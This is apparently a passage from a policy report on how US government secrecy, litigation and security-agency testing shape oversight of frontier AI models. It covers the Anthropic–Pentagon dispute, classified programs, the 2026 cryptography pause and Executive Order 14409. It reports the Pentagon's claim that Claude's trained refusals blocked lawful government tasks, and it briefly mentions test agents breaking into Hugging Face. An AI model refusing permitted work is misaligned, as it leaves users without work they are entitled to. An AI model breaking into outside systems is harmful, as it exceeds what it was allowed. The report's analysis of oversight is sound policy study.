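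| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain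 risk’ designation*.

The Pentagon used this time to replace Claude. By September most of the classified work had gone to other suppliers, and the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier, Vincent reported. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco therefore did little to preserve its place on classified networks.

### The case for Anthropic and the case for the Pentagon

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Lin accepted this in August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied section 3252. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential to national security, which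 was hard to reconcile with the designation.

The memo's main technical claim was Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic rebutted this with evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not dispute that evidence. The government argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden change. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's "black box" model, so its argument rested only on distrust of the company.

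The Pentagon's best argument, which does not depend on a hidden switch, is that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so a commander cannot be sure in advance which lawful order might trigger a refusal. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not a company's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

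In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel agreed with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. He added that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. He also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

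The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

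In Lin's account, the Pentagon's worry seems to have had little factual basis. The refusals the government cited most often occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a contractor, questioned Claude's use in it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The majority gave the Pentagon much more room to act on uncertainty than Lin did.

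The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

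The law's wording gives her position some support. "Manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests Congress had hostile conduct in mind. Anthropic had written its limits into its contracts, whereas a saboteur hides what a product will do. But the 2018 law refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which supports the majority. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

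The two rulings are compatible on most points, because the D.C. Circuit did not consider the government-wide ban or Hegseth's boycott. They conflict over whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, a right Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker case for trying to stop unrelated companies from buying Claude.

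On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, with no settlement on record.

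### Why Anthropic's limits were not independent oversight

Anthropic's contract terms might have restrained the Pentagon, but they could not provide independent oversight of either party. The company wrote the terms and had agreed to loosen most of them during negotiations, and no outsider could stop it from loosening the rest.

Anthropic also had almost no means of checking whether the Pentagon followed its usage policy. It could not see the military's prompts. The government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the system could not block anything. Lin described the policy as a purely contractual limit that the company could not enforce technically. OpenAI says its cloud-based safeguards let it do more, though outsiders cannot verify that.

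According to Anthropic's evidence in court, which the government did not rebut, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before approving it for military systems. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. This supports the view that a military customer can examine a developer's product without relying on the developer's word. But the tests served the Pentagon's needs as a user, and the public has not seen the results.

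### Has the punishment deterred anyone?

The designation could still weaken oversight if developers and their staff learned from it to keep quiet. They have some reason to worry, because Michael's memo shows that he held Anthropic's public statements against the company, along with its executive's questions about how the military had used Claude. An employee who suspected misuse would have to ask similar questions before reporting anything.

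The government did not dispute Lin's finding that its actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. At a hearing, its lawyer would not say whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and that one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

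The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably increased the pressure, though the warnings about its effects are predictions. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

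The ruling may also discourage developers from being open about how their models behave. The majority relied partly on what Anthropic's executives had said about training Claude to follow certain values. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". Every frontier developer has that problem, but one that publishes details of it gives the Pentagon more evidence to use in a designation, so a cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise publishing less.

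Rivals' contracts are weaker evidence of deterrence than they appear. Eight companies had agreements for classified systems by May, but Hegseth had already told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. OpenAI negotiated its classified agreement over a few days and announced it hours after Hegseth's post, so the punishment cannot explain why it entered talks. The threat of punishment might still have influenced the terms. Companies could also have accepted the Pentagon's terms because they wanted the business or agreed with its position.

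The government has also tried to extend its terms beyond the military. By March, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a clause requiring models to be available for any lawful government purpose. Tillipman reports that the draft would forbid an AI system from refusing a request because of its developer's policies. If every federal agency used such a clause, a developer would have to choose between keeping its limits and selling to the federal government.

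Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and employees of both companies filed a brief on its behalf in the D.C. Circuit. They took a risk, since their employers were competing for the same military work. Public criticism, including a user boycott, also led OpenAI to add a limit on domestic surveillance to its contract while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for airing its objections.

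Anthropic kept disclosing problems after the designation. It published its August risk report and gave METR close access in the fall. The government also kept working with the company. Amodei discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with White House officials in April, and the NSA had begun deploying it, according to press reports cited by Lin. A developer can apparently survive an open quarrel with the government if the government badly wants its model.

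Anthropic is also unusually rich, so its resilience is a poor guide to how a smaller company would behave. It told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A startup could not absorb a proportionate loss while it spent months in court.

There is good evidence that the dispute has made contractors wary of arguing with the Pentagon in public, but no public evidence that any developer has hidden a dangerous flaw in its model for the same reason. Such concealment would be hard to detect, though, because outsiders would not know if an engineer had decided not to report a flaw.

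### Qwest's disputed claim about the NSA

A similar claim from 2001 shows how hard it is to prove retaliation when the government's request is secret. In April 2007 a jury convicted Joseph Nacchio, former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, of insider trading. Prosecutors said he sold shares in 2001 knowing that the company was likely to miss its financial targets.

Nacchio gave a different explanation in court papers that became public that October. He said he had been confident about Qwest because he expected lucrative secret government contracts. According to him, the NSA asked for the company's help at a February 2001 meeting, he refused because he thought the request was illegal, and the agency then withheld work. James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business, also recalled that the company refused an NSA request on legal grounds.

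Nobody established that Qwest lost any contracts because it refused. The jury never heard that claim, much of the evidence that might have tested it was classified, and Nacchio had an obvious motive to make it. Even if Qwest did lose work after the meeting, a rival might have made a better offer, or officials might have worried about Qwest's finances. The verdict does not disprove retaliation, because the jury had to decide only what Nacchio knew when he sold his shares. Telephone companies that helped the NSA after September 11 later received immunity from lawsuits, so cooperating eventually proved less legally risky than it had seemed.

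Anthropic's evidence is far stronger than Nacchio's because Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media and the government had to give a court its written reasons. A developer that quietly lost a classified contract after reporting a flaw would be closer to Nacchio's position. It might suspect the reason but be unable to show the evidence to anyone who lacked a clearance.

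## How classification limits outside checks

Classification determines who may learn that a program is failing and whom they may tell. A secret program can still have strict overseers, but the department that runs it decides which of them get access, and little of what they find reaches the public.

### Clearance, need to know and special access

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its release could do. To read it, a person needs a clearance at that level, which involves a background investigation and normally requires US citizenship. Even a person with the right clearance can read only what they have a "need to know", meaning that whoever holds the information has decided that the person's work requires it.

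Special access programs further restrict classified information to people the Pentagon has individually "read in." Even a senior official with a clearance gets no access without being read in. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programs but hides their details, and it keeps the existence of others secret. The most restricted are "waived" programs, for which the defense secretary has waived the usual reports to Congress. The AI developers' known agreements cover classified networks, but the public record does not show whether any of the work belongs to a special access program.

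Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes. But only someone who has seen the information can tell whether an official has broken that rule.

### How a failed test travels upward

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer runs a classified test of a model that helps the military identify targets, and finds that it often mistakes ambulances for military vehicles. The news can stop at several points on its way up:

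1. **The engineer** may keep quiet for fear of losing a clearance, and the job with it.
2. **The company's safety team** may understand the fault best but have no clearance, so the engineer cannot describe the test to them. An outside evaluator such as METR would have the same problem.
3. **The company's cleared managers** want the next contract and may decide to fix the fault before mentioning it.
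4. **The military program manager** has promised a delivery date and can call the result preliminary.
5. **Senior officers** see a summary, in which one bad test may disappear into an average.
6. **Analysts who work for the defense secretary** could challenge that summary, but only if someone has read them into the program.
7. **Congress and the inspector general** have to know that the program exists before they can ask about it.

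In any organization, ambition and optimism can keep managers from passing on bad news. Secrecy makes this worse by also keeping the news from rival companies, reporters and colleagues in other departments who might otherwise have heard it. An engineer can bypass the managers by going to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but must find someone with the right access before giving the details.

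### What Congress and the auditors can see

Members of Congress do not need a background investigation, but their staff do. Since 1987 the law has required the Pentagon to report its special access programs to the committees that authorize and fund them.

| Overseer | What it can see | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services and appropriations committees | A yearly report on each program's costs and milestones, and 30 days' notice before a new one starts | The Pentagon reads in only a few of their staff |
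| Chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | Waived programs as well | They can consult hardly anyone else |
| Pentagon inspector general | Any Pentagon program | The defense secretary can stop some sensitive inquiries, but must tell Congress |
| GAO | Pentagon records, through cleared staff | It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence |

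The limit on GAO matters for AI because it could apply to the NSA. The yearly report mainly covers money and progress, so a committee could read that an AI program was on schedule and within budget without learning that the model had failed a safety test.

Legislators who do learn something alarming usually cannot repeat it. In May 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who both sat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned that the government had adopted a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but they could not tell the public what it was. Most Americans found out in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order for millions of telephone records. The intelligence committees can still cut a secret program's budget without explaining why, so a few informed legislators can have real power over it.

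### The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft

In 1984 the deputy defense secretary told the Navy to develop a replacement for its A-6 bombers. The new aircraft, the stealthy A-12, was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988. The contract had a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion, and the companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling themselves. The first flight was due in June 1990.

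One Pentagon office analyzed contractors' cost data independently of the armed services and often found problems before the services reported them. Abba (2026), who worked there as a senior analyst, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office could not see data on the A-12 aircraft because the program was classified. The companies and the Navy's managers had the data, which showed rising costs and delays, and they also knew the aircraft was too heavy.

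In August 1989, the Pentagon comptroller's staff wrote a draft budget paper that raised concerns about overruns and delays on the A-12 aircraft. That December, as the Soviet threat receded, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. The review's working group did not pursue the staff's concerns. In January 1990, the Navy assured the group that the work would cost less than the ceiling.

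The cost analysts finally got access on March 26, 1990, and one of them reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, checked the figures and estimated costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard this on April 4, and another official mentioned it to Cheney the next day. Betti then called the chief executives of General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas predicted none. On April 17 Betti told Cheney that the A-12 had a cost risk and a tight schedule, but identified no specific problem.

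Cheney announced on April 26 that the program would continue and gave Congress a favorable report. On May 31 the Navy ordered six production aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications, and that the overrun was too large for them to absorb.

Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's principal deputy general counsel, led an inquiry that interviewed contractors and officials under oath. In his November 1990 report, he found that the companies should have disclosed the projected overrun during Cheney's review, that the program manager had underestimated the warning signs, and that two of the manager's superiors had failed in their duties. According to Abba, one admiral had suppressed the bad cost figures to avoid distracting a senior Navy official from approving the next stage. The Navy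 forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another. It also reassigned the program manager but kept that officer on the promotion list.

The inspector general separately criticized Betti for not reconciling the conflicting estimates, and Betti resigned in December. Christensen's *SCI based EAC Upper Bound to Final Cost* reports that Cheney complained that nobody could tell him the program's final cost. Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991.

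GAO told Congress that the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion by then. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the companies had not delivered any aircraft. The Navy demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies sued, and the dispute lasted until 2014, partly because the government used the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence about stealth technology.

### How much of the failure secrecy caused

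Open programs also overrun their budgets, and secrecy did not make the A-12 heavy or expensive. Christensen (1994), in *Cost overrun optimism*, compared forecast overruns with actual ones and found that contractors and officials were too optimistic throughout the life of a contract, regardless of the type of weapon or contract or which service managed it. Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015), in *Extreme Cost Growth*, drew partly on public documents to study six Air Force programs with extreme cost growth, so public reporting had not prevented the problem there.

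Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the A-12's problems if managers had used them properly. Both companies had sound systems for tracking costs. The comptroller's staff knew enough to worry in August 1989, and Christle's estimate reached Cheney only ten days after he made it. Senior officials then gave the estimate too little weight, which could just as easily happen in an open program.

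But secrecy also made Christle less convincing. Betti considered him "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and Navy officials also noted how recently he had gained access. He was new because the program's classification had kept his office out for the first 26 months of the contract.

The delay probably cost money as well. Christle's colleague saw the problem on the first day, so the office might have found it months earlier if it had received the routine data. An earlier warning would have given Cheney time to test the Navy's assurances before the $1.198 billion order. Abba is an admiring colleague of Christle's and may overstate what the office would have achieved, but Beach's team also recommended fixing oversight gaps caused by security rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one of several causes, along with overly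 optimistic contractors and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors.

Secrecy could not hide the A-12's problems indefinitely, because an aircraft's failure to fly eventually becomes obvious. The companies had to admit the problems two weeks before the first flight was due. An AI program would lack this protection, because a flawed model can keep producing plausible answers for years.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

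The A-12 was the government's own program, but the NSA has also tried to restrict research that it did not fund or own. The agency reads foreign communications, which is harder when anyone can buy strong encryption. It also protects American communications, which strong encryption makes easier.

The National Security Agency's (NSA) influence on industry goes back at least to the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s and the government adopted for unclassified data. IBM's researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted text. They designed the cipher to resist this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Many academics suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the unexplained parts of the design. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir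 rediscovered the technique and found that those parts made the cipher stronger.

The NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. Critics immediately said it was too short, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that could find a key in days. Outsiders had correctly judged the key length, which they could see, but misjudged the feature whose purpose the NSA and IBM had hidden.

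In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that publishing cryptography papers could violate arms export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two students' papers for them because the university's lawyer thought a professor could better survive a prosecution. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, then lifted both orders after public protests.

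Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a more orderly arrangement and asked the American Council on Education to convene a group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, though they could refuse to take part or ignore the agency's objections. One member, George Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, dissented. Academic cryptography continued to grow, and the kind of work Meyer had warned about now protects most online commerce.

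Ignoring the NSA could be harder for a company than for a professor. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who worked at Xerox. Xerox withheld the paper, but a reviewer's copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Xerox sold equipment to the government, though there is no proof that this influenced its decision.

Secrecy delayed the rediscovery of some cryptographic ideas much longer than others. By 1974, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. Academics published the same ideas within about four years, whereas differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years.

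### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

AI has shortened the time such discoveries take. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three paused, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that they did. The Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) says Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google had practically stopped in November.

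The NSA is also considering lasting rules under which AI researchers might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography and the agency might see any significant result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In 1981, by contrast, academics knew the terms of the NSA's request and could refuse it.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention a pause.

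The closest the statement comes to an objection is its reference to Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with national security agencies, but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that people come to trust codes that have survived attack. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

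In a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman said that officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it. A pause could prevent theft of the results, which VandeHei reports was one of the intelligence officials' fears about China. But one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months. If those estimates are right, the pause gives defenders far less time than secrecy gave the NSA in the 1970s. The pause also stops American researchers from looking for other weaknesses. A clearance rule would exclude many of the companies' foreign experts, and some could lose access to their own work.

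The NSA did respond to what the companies told it. On December 2 it urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, and it released guidance on how to make the change. It learned of the danger early and used its authority to get others to act, which is consistent with the more hopeful view of military oversight.

The public, however, could not judge how serious the danger was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" in its own notice, but on the same day issued a statement with two other agencies that described no immediate and widespread threat. The two descriptions may be consistent, because a serious threat need not be immediate, but outsiders could not check because neither the agencies nor the companies named an affected algorithm.

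Defense contracts do not seem to explain the companies' cooperation. Anthropic had lost nearly all its classified Pentagon work by September, yet it reportedly paused along with its rivals. It may have agreed with the NSA about the danger or wanted to avoid another fight with the government.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If his report is accurate, the agency is stricter than the public record suggests. But outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to each company, or whether it objects to models that endanger the public or only to those that threaten its own intelligence work.

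### What can be published safely

Secrecy sometimes protects the public. If the companies published a working attack on encryption that banks and hospitals still use, criminals could exploit it before those institutions switched to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and organizations with fewer engineers may take longer. Spies who have stored encrypted messages could also use the attack to read them.

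An agency that keeps a weakness secret can cause harm too. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before it warned the company in early 2017. Hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw that April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many users had not installed it. A set date for reviewing each secret would make such a delay less likely.

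Much of what an overseer needs to publish would not help an attacker:

| Material | Can it be released? |
|---|---|
| How the testers worked, in general terms | Yes, though they should keep the exact questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them |
| Aggregate results, such as the share of attacks a model completed | Usually, unless there are so few tests that the figure points to a particular weakness |
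| Whether the model passed, who tested it and what happened next | Almost always |
| Which deployed system has a weakness | Usually after its users have had time to fix or replace it |
| Working attack code, weapon instructions or details of current military operations | No, unless the danger has passed |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened a system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm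 that it proves the right claim.

If a tester reports only a "pass", readers have to trust the tester, especially when the government keeps some of its model benchmarks classified. For some code-breaking claims, a company could avoid this problem by asking independent cryptographers to create a test key, then recovering the key and publishing the result without revealing its method. This would work only if the attack were practical enough to run. It would also reveal which cipher was vulnerable, so the company might have to wait to publish until users had switched to another.

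## Safety testing by agencies that also use the models

Until 2026, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department led the US government's testing of frontier models. In June of that year, President Trump gave a central part of the work to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which buys the models and now also helps decide how dangerous they are.

### How testing moved toward the security agencies

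The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The institute could not require companies to submit their models for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release, and by the end of that year it had published joint reports with its British counterpart on one model from each company. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", Mitchell reports, but Lutnick also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure.

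CAISI kept testing American models, but its best-known public reports from then on were about Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Two months later it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable model that any Chinese developer had released, according to *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a report from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such reports help American businesses decide whether a free Chinese model is safe to use, but they contain little about the safety of the models the Pentagon buys.

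CAISI's access to American models improved in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, and the agreements support tests in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce.

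Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. This access is valuable because testers who get only refusals cannot measure how much a model would help a criminal who bypassed its safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had published only a few, so the public saw little of this work even before the administration intervened.

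On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI nevertheless published a report on another Chinese model on July 17, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), which found the model about as good at hacking as one Anthropic had released in February. Officials may have paused only the reports on American models, or made an exception for a Chinese one.

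That July report was still the newest assessment on the unit's web page in November. By then the unit had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit's mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangers to national security and coordinating with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies on tests and methods.

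The White House was also taking closer control of CAISI's staff. In October, three senior officials were due to move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site, whose source was a White House official. The official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Also in October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy.

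On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year and has had no permanent director since Collin Burns was removed and Chris Fall resigned.

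CAISI was never independent of the administration, because the commerce secretary, who oversees it, is a political appointee. But NIST is a scientific agency, and its managers separated the testers from the president's advisers. Testers who report directly to those advisers lose that protection.

### What section 3 of the order provides

The government published the order itself, as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a testing arrangement with five parts:

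1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.
2. The NSA director determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon.
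3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". The terms are supposed to protect the developer's secrets and restrict how agencies use the model.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

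The developer's part in all of this is voluntary, and section 3 does not authorize any compulsory license or permit for releasing a model.

The order gives the NSA director unusual authority. The director must consult other officials about the threshold, but not the commerce secretary, so the department with the most experience testing these models could have no say in which ones are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray add that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are classified. Companies and citizens can normally comment on a draft federal rule, but nobody outside the government could comment on these criteria.

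The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. CAISSI's mandate includes biological and chemical dangers, but the order creates no early-access arrangement for them.

The access period also depends on a planned release, but some of the worst known incidents have happened before release. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. A developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use would have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

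The order also sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the arrangement covers models that score high. If one of these models turns out to be dangerous, the order doesn't specify what the government should do or require the developer to fix anything.

The missing details might be in the framework that officials wrote to carry out section 3. Officials reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules". The administration finalized the framework that month but had not released it by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing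 AI models remains hidden*). It was still unreleased in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Officials have not said who takes part. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but would not name the participating companies. Testers have good reason to hide their exact questions from developers, but that does not justify hiding the list of participants or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

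### How voluntary the tests are

The order could not have made testing compulsory by itself. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration would have needed either an existing law that allowed this, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress.

The government soon showed that it had other ways to stop a release. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision was arbitrary. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could get around a model's safeguards, and did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

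Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for customers. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, which took place the next day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, but its central evidence is OpenAI's own announcement. The center also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

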